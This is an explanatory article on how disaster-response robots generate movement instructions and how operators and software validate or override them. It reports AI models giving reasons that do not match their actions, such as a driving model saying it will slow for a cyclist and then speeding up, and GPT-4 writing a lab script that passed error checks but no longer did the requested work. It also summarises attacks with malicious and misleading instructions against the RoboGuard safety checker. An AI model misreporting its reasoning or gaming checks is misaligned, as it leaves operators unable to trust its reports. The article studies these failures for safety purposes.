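# Human validation and override of machine-generated movement instructions in disaster-response robots

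## Rescue robots and the people who supervise them

A rescue robot is a mobile machine that enters a disaster site ahead of people or instead of them. It carries cameras and other sensors, and sometimes supplies. Its operator, the person who supervises or drives it, usually stays at a distance. Early rescue robots moved only when an operator pushed a joystick. Many current ones plan their own movements for minutes at a time, and in some experimental systems a language model writes the list of places to visit. The operator of such a robot has to judge whether its next movement makes sense and step in if it doesn't. This judging is usually called validation, whether a person or a program does it. An override is any human action that stops, replaces or changes what the robot's software has ordered.

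### Searching a collapsed building

When a building collapses, most survivors still inside are in voids, the pockets left by fallen slabs and furniture. Search teams clear the surface first and then work inward with dogs, listening devices and cameras on poles. Working inward is dangerous because standing walls can fall, gas can leak, and a rescuer's weight can shift the rubble onto the person underneath. Robots are most useful where a hole is too small for a person or the commander thinks the structure is too unstable to send anyone in.

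Ground robots for this work can be tracked, wheeled or legged. Tracked robots run on belts, like tanks, and some have flippers, short extra tracks that swing down to lever the body over a step. Wheeled robots are fast on floors and roads but get stuck on obstacles that are tall relative to their wheels. Legged robots, mostly four-legged "robot dogs", can climb stairs and step over debris, but they can also fall over, which low tracked robots rarely do.

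### From a sensor reading to a turning motor

Each movement of a self-driving robot results from a chain of calculations. *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, a search system built for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The chain starts with a camera that captures a colour image and the distance to each part of the scene.

Those distances are relative to the camera. To place them on a map, the software needs the robot's pose, meaning its position and orientation. On flat ground, the pose consists of x, y and a heading θ. The simplest way to get it is odometry, which adds up small measured movements. On a tracked robot, sensors measure how far each track has run. If the tracks are a distance b apart and have run d_left and d_right since the last update, the robot has moved forward by (d_left + d_right)/2 and turned by (d_right − d_left)/b. With tracks 0.4 m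 apart, if the left track has run 2 cm and the right track 3 cm, the robot has moved 2.5 cm forward and turned 0.025 radians (about 1.4°) to the left. The software adds each new movement to the old pose many times a second. It cannot detect from these measurements alone that a track has slipped, and the errors add up.

The standard remedy is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The software compares each new scan with the map it has built so far, finds the pose at which the two fit best, corrects its estimate, and then adds the scan to the map. The map and the pose estimate are used to correct each other, so a bad fit makes both less accurate. Even small errors matter. Kafkasyali and colleagues calculate that a 1° error in the camera's estimated direction places an object ten metres away 17.5 cm to the side of its true position.

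With a pose in hand, the software can update the map. SAFARI traces a line from the camera to every measured surface point. The space that the line crosses collects evidence of being empty, the spot where it ends collects evidence of being solid, and the software then flattens all this into a grid of cells. From the h "solid" and m "empty" counts in a cell it computes an intensity

λ = (1/ε) · ln(1 + h/m),

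where ε is the area over which the measurement might be off. λ is the expected number of collisions per square metre. The chance of at least one collision along a path is then

P = 1 − exp(−Δa · Σλ),

where Δa is the area of one cell and the sum runs over the cells that the robot's body would sweep. The software also estimates the height and slope of the ground, blocks cells that are too steep or that contain a step, and widens every obstacle to allow for the size of the robot.

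SAFARI then plans a path. It looks for frontiers, where well-observed ground meets ground it has not yet observed well enough, and scores them mainly by how much is left to see. A standard search algorithm finds a rough route to the highest-scoring frontier, and a second planner works out the next few poses along it, balancing new information against risk and distance. Unmapped ground counts as unsafe. The map updates only twice a second, which limits how fast the robot can sensibly walk.

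The path then becomes a stream of velocity orders, each typically a forward speed and a turning rate. For the tracked robot above, an order to move forward at 0.4 m/s while turning left at 0.5 radians per second means running the right track at 0.5 m/s and the left at 0.3 m/s. A motor controller adjusts the current until the tracks reach those speeds. A legged robot needs one more program to convert the order into footsteps and joint movements. The term "movement instruction" can refer to any of these, from the list of places to the speed of one track.

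The planned path an operator sees on a map is produced late in this chain. It may be reasonable given the map even when the map is wrong about the rubble.

### Three ways of driving, and what an operator can check

In direct driving, or teleoperation, the operator controls each movement by hand while watching live video from the robot, so there is no plan to approve beforehand. The operator checks the scene through the camera, which can show very little. At a 2003 exercise in Lebanon, Indiana, organisers hid mannequins in an abandoned library and demolished it. Many participants missed mannequins because of the darkness and the robots' narrow field of view, and wireless robots often lost their connection in the rubble.

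In waypoint control, the operator marks a place on the map, called a waypoint, and the robot works out its own route there, so the operator doesn't have to direct each movement. Before the robot sets off, the operator can compare the route with the camera image and move the waypoint if the route crosses a hazard. This check depends on the map being accurate and the operator having time to make it.

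Under supervisory control, the robot carries out a whole mission by itself while the operator watches and can intervene. In SAFARI, the people running the mission supply a boundary, the kinds of object to look for and a few settings. The robot picks its own destinations, too many and too quickly for anyone to approve each one carefully. A supervisor can mostly check only the set-up beforehand and, once the mission starts, whether the robot's behaviour and map look plausible.

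Set-up errors can be hard to see from the results. At a roadside site, Kafkasyali and colleagues ran two missions that differed only in the object size that the software assumed. Both covered more than 99% of the accessible ground. With an assumed radius of 20 cm the robot found all eight objects that the researchers had laid out, and with 1.2 m it found four, because the software took a glance from far away as good evidence that nothing was there. An operator watching the coverage figure would have seen two equally thorough searches. (One run of each is thin evidence for the size of the effect, but the mechanism is clear enough.)

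### Two real collapses

The World Trade Center response in September 2001 is generally counted as the first use of robots in the emergency phase of a disaster. Operators drove the robots, mostly small tracked machines, by hand. The robots repeatedly got stuck or broke in the rubble, and they found no survivors. In *Human-Robot Interactions During the Robot-Assisted Urban Search and Rescue Response...*, Casper and Murphy (2003) studied the records of the operation. Many of their recommendations concern the operators more than the hardware. They called for interfaces that help operators make sense of what they see, and for explicit models of the robot's state and of what it had already observed.

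In April 2023 a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan. The fire department judged the remaining structure too dangerous for its crews and sent in drones and a Spot, a four-legged robot from the US company Boston Dynamics. The robot fell on the rubble. One fall is weak evidence about legged robots in general, but this one happened at a real collapse, on the kind of ground that people cite as the reason for giving robots legs.

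Robin Murphy, the second author of the World Trade Center study, has spent much of her career documenting how robots underperform in the field. Her case studies led David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, to propose what he called (Robin) Murphy's law of autonomy: a deployment of robots "will fall short of the target level of autonomy". Under this law, the shortfall also creates or worsens a lack of ways for the robots to coordinate with the people responsible for dealing with the problem. A team that expects a robot to drive itself is likely to build poor manual controls, which its operators then need when the robot can't drive itself.

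### How autonomous rescue robots are now

The best recent figures come from trials and competitions rather than deployments, and the organisers choose the ground, limit the time and have staff on hand. The same is true of tests by emergency services. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Evaluates MANET Systems and Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes one in El Paso, Texas, where a robot based on Spot delivered medical supplies inside a multi-storey building while the responders stayed back. In another scenario, it carried sensors into potentially hazardous places while operators monitored the readings and live video remotely.

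In this field, a robot described as "autonomous" can still have a human operator. The rules of the rescue-robot league of RoboCup (2026), an international robotics competition, describe autonomy as a way to reduce the operator's mental load and minimize interventions.

SAFARI has about the best published results for a legged robot near a collapse. Over 11 missions at three outdoor sites, the robot ran without operator intervention 97.6% of the time. Operators took over 11 times, in three of the missions, for a total of just over two minutes out of about ninety. Some takeovers were precautions because the robot was walking straight at an obstacle. Others followed errors in the robot's estimated pose. When the camera swung quickly on its mount, obstacles on the map shifted onto the robot's own position, and the planner could not find a path out. In one mission, an operator also hurried the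 search along because the robot was overheating and low on battery.

Three of the missions took place beside a partly collapsed building, with four objects to find each time.

| Mission | Duration | Accessible area | Operator takeovers | Objects found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M09 | 147 s | 63 m² | 2, about 10 s each | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| M10 | 221 s | 97 m² | 0 | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| M11 | 218 s | 112 m² | 0 | 1 of 4 | 1 |

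Kafkasyali and colleagues report 100% coverage for all three, measured as a percentage of the ground that the robot's own final map counted as reachable. In M10 this was about half of the area inside the mission boundary. If the map wrongly marked a passage as blocked, the figure would not drop. The robot also found only half of the objects at this site, and in M10 the software mistook rubble for a human. The walking was close to autonomous, but it lasted less than ten minutes in total and was on ground that the planner had judged passable. This is evidence about searching around a collapsed building, but little evidence about climbing over or into one. The robot also carried a satellite positioning receiver, and satellite signals don't reliably get through concrete.

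The DARPA Triage Challenge was a three-year contest run by the US military's research agency, in which teams used drones and ground robots to find and assess casualties. Tucker (2026) reports that fourteen teams competed in the final, held in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training ground in College Station, Texas, with actors and manikins as the casualties.

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) define teleoperation as any human intervention with a controller, keyboard or mouse. Every team had to be able to take over in an emergency. Officials timed teleoperation by where team members were. The controllers lay on a table, and the supervisor's computer had a four-foot zone around it. The clock ran while a team member was inside the zone or touching the table, and each visit added at least one second. While robots were on the course, the supervisor could only drive them, communicate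 for safety reasons or trigger an emergency stop, and could not correct the software's medical assessments.

In the lanes where robots worked alongside medics, a crew of six could field up to ten machines. The rules required a dedicated operator for each machine under manual control, so no crew could drive all ten by hand. In the championship round, the supervisors sat in a tent away from the course, and a team would lose the run if it described the course to them by radio. This was fairly close to a real search, where the operator sees only what the robot sees.

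To qualify for the lanes with medics, a team had to operate autonomously for at least 60% of each run in three of the preliminary tests. Reaching 60% again in the lanes with medics earned a 15-point bonus on a score of 100. DARPA's public outline of the final, *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, gives "full autonomy" as the entry condition, but the 60% threshold allowed people to drive for up to 40% of the time.

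The winner seems to have used nearly all of that allowance. Herschbach (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, reports that the university's RoboScout team won the $1.5 million top prize with a group of drones and robot dogs. *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* (UA.News, 2026), a Polish-language summary of an Ars Technica article, says the team used manual control for almost 40% of each run, although its systems can operate autonomously. The figure is second-hand and combines drones with ground robots. It is also suspiciously close to the limit. A team loses nothing by driving for 39% of a run, so it has every reason to do so whenever a person is a little faster or safer than the software. The figure therefore probably reflects the scoring as much as the technology. If it comes from DARPA's clock, it also includes time when someone stood at the controls without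 steering.

UA.News also reports that RoboScout and the medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. This result is encouraging for robots as helpers, but it can't be credited to autonomy alone because people drove part of the time.

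## How movement instructions are generated and written so that people can read them

When software drives a robot, the operator has to work out where the robot will go from the software's output, most of which is meant for other programs. An instruction written as a place name or a sentence is easier to read than a stream of speeds, but it leaves the robot to compute more of the movement.

### A robot, a wall and an opening

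A small example makes the forms easier to compare. Seen from above, a robot is a disc 0.5 m across. It faces a wall that starts 4.0 m ahead of the robot's centre and ends at 4.5 m, with an opening 0.9 m wide straight ahead. The operator sees this command stream, meaning the sequence of movement instructions that the software sends to the robot:

*forward 5 m at 0.4 m/s; turn left 90°; forward 2 m*

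Anyone can read this instruction. The opening is 0.4 m wider than the robot, which leaves 0.2 m on each side if the robot drives exactly through the middle. The robot's front edge enters the opening after 3.75 m, or about 9.4 seconds, and its rear edge leaves at 4.75 m, 2.5 seconds later. At 5 m the robot stops with its rear edge 0.25 m past the wall, turns, and drives along the far side of the wall at that distance.

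The operator can't get any of this from the text, which leaves out the wall, the opening and the 0.2 m clearance. If the robot started 0.3 m further to the left, the text would be the same, but the robot would hit the wall. The text also leaves out the turning rate and the speed of the last leg, so another program has to supply them.

### The same movement in six forms

The first form in the table contains the least information per message. Coordinates are measured from the robot's starting point, with x pointing forward and y pointing left.

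| Form | The example in this form | How often the software sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity messages | 0.4 m/s forward, 0 radians/s turning, repeated | often 10 to 20 times a second |
| Step list | forward 5 m at 0.4 m/s; turn left 90°; forward 2 m | once per step or per list |
| Waypoint | go to x = 5.0, y = 2.0 | once per destination |
| Behaviour tree | if the opening is at least 0.7 m wide, drive through; otherwise stop and call the operator | loaded once, then re-run several times a second |
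| Structured text (JSON) | `{"action": "forward", "distance_m": 5, "speed": 0.4}` | from several times a second to once per mission |
| Program code | `while distance() < 5 and gap() > 0.7: drive(0.4)` | once; the running program then sends velocities |

Velocity messages come from the program that follows the planned path or from an operator's joystick. Many robots send them through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. Its older navigation program, move_base, sends twenty a second by default, so the first leg of the example becomes 250 identical messages. A reader can check that the speed stays below a limit and that the robot is turning the expected way. A robot with forward speed v and turning rate ω follows a circle of radius v/ω, so 0.4 m/s and 0.5 radians per second give a radius of 0.8 m. To find out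 where the robot will end up, the reader would have to add up every message so far, which is impractical by eye.

Step lists can come straight from a language model, or an ordinary program can derive them from a planned path. A path planner's route is a long list of map points, perhaps one every 5 cm. To shorten it, a program draws a straight line from the first point to the last and finds the point farthest from that line. If this point is farther away than a set tolerance, the program keeps it as a corner and repeats the procedure on both halves. For each pair of neighbouring corners it then calculates the length and direction of the leg:

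dᵢ = √((xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² + (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

φᵢ = atan2(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)

The function atan2 converts a sideways and a forward distance into an angle. The turn at each corner is φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁, brought into the range from −180° to 180°. A route with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3.73, 1) has two 2 m legs with directions of 0° and 30°, so it becomes "forward 2 m, turn left 30°, forward 2 m".

The conversion loses some accuracy. With a tolerance of 10 cm, a straightened leg can pass 10 cm closer to an obstacle than the planned curve did, which is half the clearance in the example. Rounding a 32° turn to 30° moves the end of a following 5 m leg sideways by about 17 cm. If the robot follows the original path and the list is only for display, the operator is reading a slightly wrong description. If the robot follows the list, the rounded numbers become its actual route. The operator can't tell from the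 text which of these a given interface does.

Waypoints come from operators, from exploration software like SAFARI's, or from language models. A person reading a waypoint can judge the destination but not the route the robot will take. For example, the point (5, 2) lies behind the wall, and the planner could carry out the instruction by going through the opening or around the end of the wall.

Engineers usually write behaviour trees by hand before the mission. A tree consists of conditions and actions, and the software runs through it from the top several times a second. Each part returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence runs its parts in order and stops if one fails, while a fallback tries alternatives until one succeeds. A person can read the tree beforehand to find out what the robot will do when something goes wrong. The version in the table also includes the opening and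 a minimum width, but the reader can't tell from it whether the robot will measure the width correctly.

JSON is a text format made of labelled values, and it can hold any of the forms above. Its main advantage is that a program can reject a message with a missing label or an impossible value before the robot moves. Program code can contain more, including the conditions for stopping, but the reader has to know how to program and needs time to read it.

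### From a sentence to a wheel speed

People directing a rescue tend to talk about priorities, hazards and where they think victims are. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) proposes using a language model to interpret such directions for a team of rescue robots. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (Pollini, Guterres and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system, built for a simulated wheeled robot, that makes it easier to see how language is converted into movement instructions.

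A speech recognition service first turns the operator's spoken command into text. A program sends the text to one of OpenAI's GPT models, with instructions to convert all units to metres and metres per second, fill in missing values and answer in a fixed wording. It then splits the answer into words and reads them by position. If the first word is "move", the second is the direction, the third is the distance and the seventh is the speed. (One extra word in the answer would be enough to make the program read the wrong one.)

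For a forward movement, the program divides the distance by the speed and sends velocity messages for that long, so "forward 5 m at 0.4 m/s" means "drive forward for 12.5 seconds". The system doesn't measure whether the robot has covered 5 m, although a reader would naturally take that figure for a measured distance. If the robot's tracks or wheels slip, the distance it covers can differ considerably from 5 m. For a turn, the program keeps the robot turning until its motion sensor reports the right angle.

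Pollini and colleagues tested 20 commands recorded in a quiet room. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both produced a usable instruction every time, with average response times of 1.2 and 1.8 seconds. The test was small and the commands were short, but turning a clear sentence into a clear instruction seems to be the easy part of the task.

### Written plans on a robot dog

Muhtadin, Vincentius and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model*, tested longer plans on a real four-legged robot, the Jueying Lite 3. It walked on one floor of a university building that the researchers had mapped beforehand. Users typed requests in Indonesian on a web page, and Google's Gemini model returned a JSON list of places to visit. The model's prompt contained a list of permitted actions, rules against inventing waypoints, and worked examples. A program then passed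 the places to move_base, which planned the walking routes.

One user wanted to fetch something from the lab cupboard and then solder it. Gemini's plan had two entries. The first was `{"command": "goto", "parameters": {"waypoint": "depan_lemari"}}`, where `depan_lemari` means "in front of the cupboard". The second sent the robot to the soldering table, which the user had clearly implied but not mentioned.

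| Type of trip | Trials | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one room | 15 | 100% | 45 s |
| Between nearby rooms | 25 | 96% | 68 s |
| Between distant rooms | 20 | 90% | 90 s |
| Across several zones | 20 | 100% | 131 s |

In total, 77 of the 80 trials succeeded. Muhtadin and colleagues report no errors of meaning in the JSON and suggest improvements to the navigation, such as rechecking the path on the way. The result is good, but Gemini was choosing from a short list of places that people had already named and located, and nobody has made such a list for the inside of a collapsed building.

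Even these tidy plans can be hard to check. In another trial the user asked for the lift nearest to the pantry, and the plan ended at `lift_jauh` ("far lift"). This is probably correct, because the name seems to describe the distance from the robot's home position in the lab, but an operator who didn't know that would suspect a mistake. The plan also doesn't show that the request was inconsistent. The user was on the ninth floor and had an event on the tenth, but wanted to take the lift down.

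### Valid commands that were wrong

In the quadruped study, the language model picked destinations and conventional software did the driving. Ewald, Rogowski and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cognitive Capabilities of Large Language Models*, let the model choose each small movement. Their robot was a small four-wheeled machine with a camera and an ultrasonic distance sensor. A server ran LLaVA-7B, an openly available model that accepts both images and text, and about five times a second it produced a sentence about the scene and a JSON command with five values:

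- m, the direction (forward, backward, left, right or stop)
- s, the speed in per cent
- t, the turning angle in degrees
- d, the duration in seconds
- r, a written reason for the decision.

The robot's own computer checked each command. It rejected unknown directions, limited the speed to 100% and the duration to 4 seconds, and stopped the robot if the sensor measured less than 25 cm to an obstacle. If a command failed the format check, the robot stopped.

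The researchers compared three set-ups in a lecture hall with furniture and students in it. "Custom" LLaVA is the standard model with more detailed instructions and different output settings. Llama 3 received a text description of obstacles and the distance reading instead of the camera image. "Coherence" is the share of written reasons that fitted the scene, and safety events are collisions, near misses and forced stops.

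| Model | Valid JSON | Coherence | Safety events | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, custom | 96.2% | 94.5% | 0% | 185 ms |
| LLaVA-7B, standard | 88.7% | 82.1% | 4.5% | 240 ms |
| Llama 3, text only | 100% | 61.3% | 21.5% | 155 ms |

The model that produced perfect JSON was by far the most dangerous. According to Ewald and colleagues, it often issued forward commands when there was no room, and the distance sensor had to stop the robot. A format check only establishes that the robot can carry out a command. "Forward, full speed, 4 seconds" passes because it has a known direction and permitted values, but at the robot's top speed of 0.2 m/s it covers 0.8 m, which is too far if a table is half a metre away.

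The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Each model completed only ten runs, and the article doesn't give the number of commands behind the percentages. A reviewer complained that the results were single figures without a measure of spread. Ewald and colleagues replied that they had added confidence intervals for the share of valid JSON, but the published article says it describes stability in words instead. Still, the gap between 0% and 21.5% is large, and the explanation is plausible because a model without a camera image can't detect the chairs.

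### Models that write their own programs

A model can also write the control program itself. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as a coding agent that writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again without help. The model gets a task, the robot's documentation and access to the robot's ROS 2 software, and it decides when to take a picture and when to move.

All the tests took place in simulation, and most involved robot arms. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of trials on CaP-Bench, a set of seven handling tasks, and in 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects around and changes the tasks. It succeeded in only 39.4% on RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks for robots that can also drive around. Of the three benchmarks, RoboCasa365 is the most similar to a rescue robot's work, though the similarity is limited.

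Some of these programs are quite informative. One program for opening a drawer pulled in short bursts and stopped if the gap between the robot's fingers fell below 8 mm or the drawer no longer moved, and a programmer could check those conditions. Half of the trials on the first two benchmarks involved feedback of this kind. Other passages are harder to follow. A program for locating a nut on a table subtracts camera distances from 2.0 and keeps everything between 0.825 and 1.3. The arithmetic is simple, but the reader has to guess that 2.0 is probably the height of the camera in metres.

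Chu and colleagues also reviewed 413 failed trials. In 14 of them, the agent opened a drawer 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the benchmark required more than 140 mm. The task description didn't include this number, much as the example's command stream doesn't include the clearance, so a reader would have found nothing wrong with the program. In another case, the agent measured the width of a handle and then commanded the wrong gripper width. A reader could catch that error, but only by comparing the command with the measurement.

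The simulator paused while the agent was thinking, so slow planning did no harm. On a real site, the rubble might shift while the agent plans. Chu and colleagues also warn that the agent's own stopping conditions may be missing or wrong, and they want separate motion limits, collision checks and emergency stops on any physical robot.

### Commands for a walking humanoid

*HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the model less freedom. The model controls a two-legged Unitree G1 robot and can make only two kinds of call. A "perceive" call returns the three-dimensional position of any points that the model selects in the camera image, and an "execute" call moves the body. For example, an "execute" call containing `"walk": {"target": [0.22, 0.01], "turn_deg": 0}` sends the robot 22 cm forward and 1 cm to the left without turning.

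This is precise and fairly easy to read, but the coordinates are measured from where the robot stood when it last took a picture. Once the robot has walked, the software warns the model that the old coordinates no longer apply, so someone reading the log later has to match each coordinate with the right picture. The reply to each command lists the planned and measured positions of each hand side by side, which lets a reader see whether the hand got there. This would be useful for rescue robots too.

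The same command can also produce very different movements depending on the motion controller, even though the operator would read the same instruction. Lu and colleagues fed identical planned movements to several controllers in simulation. With their own controller, the walking error was about 3 to 5% of the planned distance. With another, SONIC, the robot covered 90% of a forward walk but only 6% of a side step.

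After training on five basic tasks, the model succeeded in 51.1% of trials on SIMPLE, a simulated benchmark whose tasks it had not practised. A separately trained version without the "perceive" call succeeded in 2.8%, which suggests that the model needs measured positions rather than estimates from the picture. In tests with the real robot on flat indoor floors, it carried a box to another table in 13 of 20 attempts and walked around obstacles to a stool in 6 of 10. Each command runs to its end before the model receives a new picture, so if something goes wrong halfway through a walk, only the operator or some other safety system can react.

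### Whether the stated reason matches the movement

Many of these models also generate reasons for their commands. These appeal to operators because a reason can include information that the command leaves out. In the example, the model might add "the opening ahead is clear, so I am driving through it". However, this explanation could be wrong about the scene, or it could be accurate but have had no influence on the command.

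The LLaVA-7B robot produced reasons of the first kind. In one case, the standard version reported an obstacle that was really glare on a metal chair. In several others, the reason focused on irrelevant shadows or reflections, but the command was safe. Bad reasons can also lead to bad commands. When Lu and colleagues trained their humanoid's model to write out its reasoning, its best success rate on SIMPLE dropped from 98.9% to 89.4%. The most common cause was a badly chosen measuring point. The model would select a spot on the table behind a box, measure the box as several times deeper than it was, and calculate the next movement from that measurement.

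It is harder to find out whether a stated reason influenced the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot model's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much the action depends on the text. The researchers interrupt the model partway through its reasoning, force it to choose an action, and measure how much this action differs from the one it chooses after its full reasoning. If the two are nearly the same, the rest of the text made little difference. In tests with a simulated robot arm, the difference was notably small when the model had to act before writing any reasoning, probably because its developers had started from a model that never needed written reasoning to act.

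The largest-scale evidence comes from self-driving cars. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tested models that describe the road, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then output a path. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another AI model, judged whether these parts were consistent with each other in about 20,000 scenes. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the majority of four human judges in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the question. A driving model trained to produce accurate paths gave a justification consistent with its path 59.1% of the time, and all the parts were consistent in only 43.4% of cases. Training that also rewarded consistency raised these figures to 71.1% and 61.4%, but made the paths slightly less accurate.

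The models did worse with unusual dangers. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 road scenes. In one scene, a model's explanation was that it should slow down for a cyclist, but it then sped up. Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model, produced an explanation that it would yield, but steered without braking. Across all the scenes, Alpamayo identified the danger and responded accordingly in only 4.6% of cases, and the best model did so in 7.6%. None of the models had trained on generated images, so these percentages are weak evidence about real driving. The cyclist case is still a serious warning for anyone who plans to supervise a robot by reading its explanations, because rubble contains many things that are rare in a model's training data.

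Even when the model's stated reason fits the movement, the model may have reached its decision in some other way. Foutter and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which someone changes the model's text from "keep lane" to "turn right" and checks whether the path also turns right. They consider this impractical as a training target and measured consistency instead, so their figures can show that an explanation is false but not that it is true. None of these experiments used a rescue robot, and the size of the problem in rescue robots is unknown. For now, an operator who reads "slowing down for an obstacle" should check the speed in the command stream before believing it.

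## Checking instructions before the robot moves

Before a robot carries out an instruction, its software can check the format and the limits, test the path against the map, run the instruction in a simulator and compare it with written rules. The operator's approval usually comes last because a person's time is the scarcest resource. Not every robot has all of these checks.

The table applies them to the wall example, in which a robot 0.5 m across has to drive 5 m forward through a 0.9 m opening, turn left and drive another 2 m.

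| Check | A mistake it would catch | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format and limits | a speed of 40 m/s instead of 0.4 | a left turn where the operator meant right |
| Map | a path that starts 0.3 m too far left and hits the wall | a cable across the opening that isn't on the map |
| Simulation | a speed too high for the robot to stop after 5 m | a floor that gives way |
| Written rules | entering the opening without measuring its width | a danger that nobody wrote a rule about |
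| Operator approval | driving away from the spot where someone heard knocking | anything the screen doesn't show |

### Format, limits and the map

Format and limit checks take a fraction of a second, but a command can pass them and still be dangerous, as with the text-only Llama 3 model in the lecture hall. It can also differ from what the operator asked for. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots and other machines, cites a test called Planetarium. In it, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal language for planning software. The software could read 96.1% of the translations and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% matched the description, so a robot could receive a workable plan for the wrong task.

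To check for collisions, the software moves an outline of the robot along the planned path in small steps and checks whether it overlaps any occupied map cells. A common shortcut is to widen every obstacle by the robot's radius and treat the robot as a point. In the example, widening both sides of the opening by 0.25 m leaves a strip 0.4 m wide for the robot's centre, so a path down the middle passes but a path 0.3 m to the left fails.

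This result holds for the map and the software's estimate of the robot's pose. If the robot's real heading differs from the estimate by a little over 2.5°, the robot will be 20 cm to one side by the far edge of the wall and will scrape the opening despite passing the check.

A map check can also block safe movements. *Collaborative Autonomy Between High-level Behaviors and Human Operators for Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Romay, Kohlbrecher and colleagues, 2016) describes humanoid robots whose planning software sometimes found no safe movement because sensor noise had added false obstacles to the map. If this kept happening, an operator reset the map. A reset presumably also removes real obstacles until the sensors detect them again, so an operator who gets used to resetting the map after false alarms may also reset it when the obstacle is real.

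### Simulation

A simulator runs the instruction on a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings. Unlike a map check, it can include momentum, timing and the robot's own motion controller. Li and colleagues describe a set-up for industrial robot arms in which the manufacturer's simulator exposed a wrong release height for a suction gripper and targets that the arm couldn't reach. Checks on the program's text had missed both.

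Researchers rarely measure how often a success in simulation carries over to the real robot, and the survey includes only a few figures. ReSkill rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation and developed its programs there. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Another system, Agentic RSR, solved ten tasks in simulation, and eight of them also worked on the real robot. Tests on recorded data can be much more misleading. In a study of robotic endoscopy, replaying recorded data suggested that a combination of controllers would work, but all 16 physical insertions with it failed, each ending in an emergency stop.

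Rubble is hard to simulate because the simulator needs an estimate of how well the robot will grip. Suppose the example robot runs on tracks 0.4 m apart. With perfect grip, it passes through the middle of the opening. If the left track loses 1% of its travel and nothing corrects the heading, the robot drifts about 25 cm to the left by the far edge of the wall, more than the 20 cm it has to spare. A single simulated run with perfect grip would not show this drift. Running the instruction many times with different amounts of slip would at least show how small the margin is.

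Feeding a simulator's error messages back to the language model can also lead it to write a script that runs without errors but doesn't do what was asked. This happened in an early system that used GPT-4 to write scripts for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. For one long procedure, GPT-4 eventually worked around the errors with a script that no longer performed the operations the researchers had requested.

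### Rules written in logic

Some requirements concern the order of events. For example, a rescue team might decide that the robot must not enter an opening before it has measured the opening's width. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for requirements of this kind. *U-Define* (2026), a study of planning with language models, lists other examples, such as a temperature that must always stay below a threshold or a request that must eventually get a response. The team's rule would be

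¬inside W measured

The sign ¬ means "not", and W stands for "weak until". "Inside" is true while the robot is in the opening, and "measured" becomes true once the robot has measured the opening's width. The rule holds if "inside" is false at every step before "measured" becomes true. If the robot never measures the width, it must never enter the opening.

To check the instruction, the software turns it into a sequence of states. At the start, "inside" and "measured" are both false. After 3.75 m the robot's front edge enters the opening, so "inside" becomes true while "measured" is still false, and the instruction fails. The instruction "forward 3 m; measure the opening; forward 2 m" would pass. If a plan has branches, as a behaviour tree does, a program called a model checker examines every possible sequence.

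A related notation, signal temporal logic, works with measured quantities and gives a margin as well as a yes or no. If the rule is that the robot must always stay at least 0.1 m from any obstacle, the margin is

ρ = min over time of (clearance − 0.1 m).

In the example, the smallest clearance is 0.2 m, so ρ is 0.1 m. A negative ρ would mean the plan breaks the rule. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses this notation to check a language model's plans for crossed obstacles, wrong targets and places visited in the wrong order. It checks timing separately, so the model can revise it without choosing new places.

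Safety rules need a separate check because a plan can reach its goal and still be dangerous. In *SLoSa* (2026), the software tests a plan against the safety rules only after it has found that the robot could carry out the whole plan. Any plan that fails the safety test would therefore have passed a check that covered only whether the task was possible.

Rule checks can work well on real robots. According to Li and colleagues, a system called Lang2LTL correctly translated 52 spoken-style commands for a Spot robot into linear temporal logic (LTL). Twelve of the commands were impossible to carry out, and the planning software rejected them all. Code as Policies, in which a language model writes the robot's program directly, produced acceptable movements for 23 of the 52 commands and didn't explicitly recognise the impossible ones. However, it handled variations in phrasing better than Lang2LTL.

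The results are less consistent when someone tries to get around the rules. RoboGuard, which checks plans against safety rules written in temporal logic, reduced the share of unsafe plans that a robot carried out from over 92% to below 3% in its developers' tests with malicious instructions. In a later benchmark with another robot model, it reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 81% to 31%, but another type, based on misleading descriptions, still succeeded 94% of the time. Few people will try to trick a rescue robot, but the drop in performance suggests that a good score on one set of instructions may not carry over to another.

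Rule checks can also fail in more ordinary ways. *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) points out that someone has to list every unsafe condition in advance. This is feasible for speed limits and no-go areas but much harder for the inside of a collapsed building. In *SafePlan* (2025), the language model helps write the conditions that its own plan must satisfy. This saves work, but if the model misinterprets the request, the same error can appear in both the plan and the conditions.

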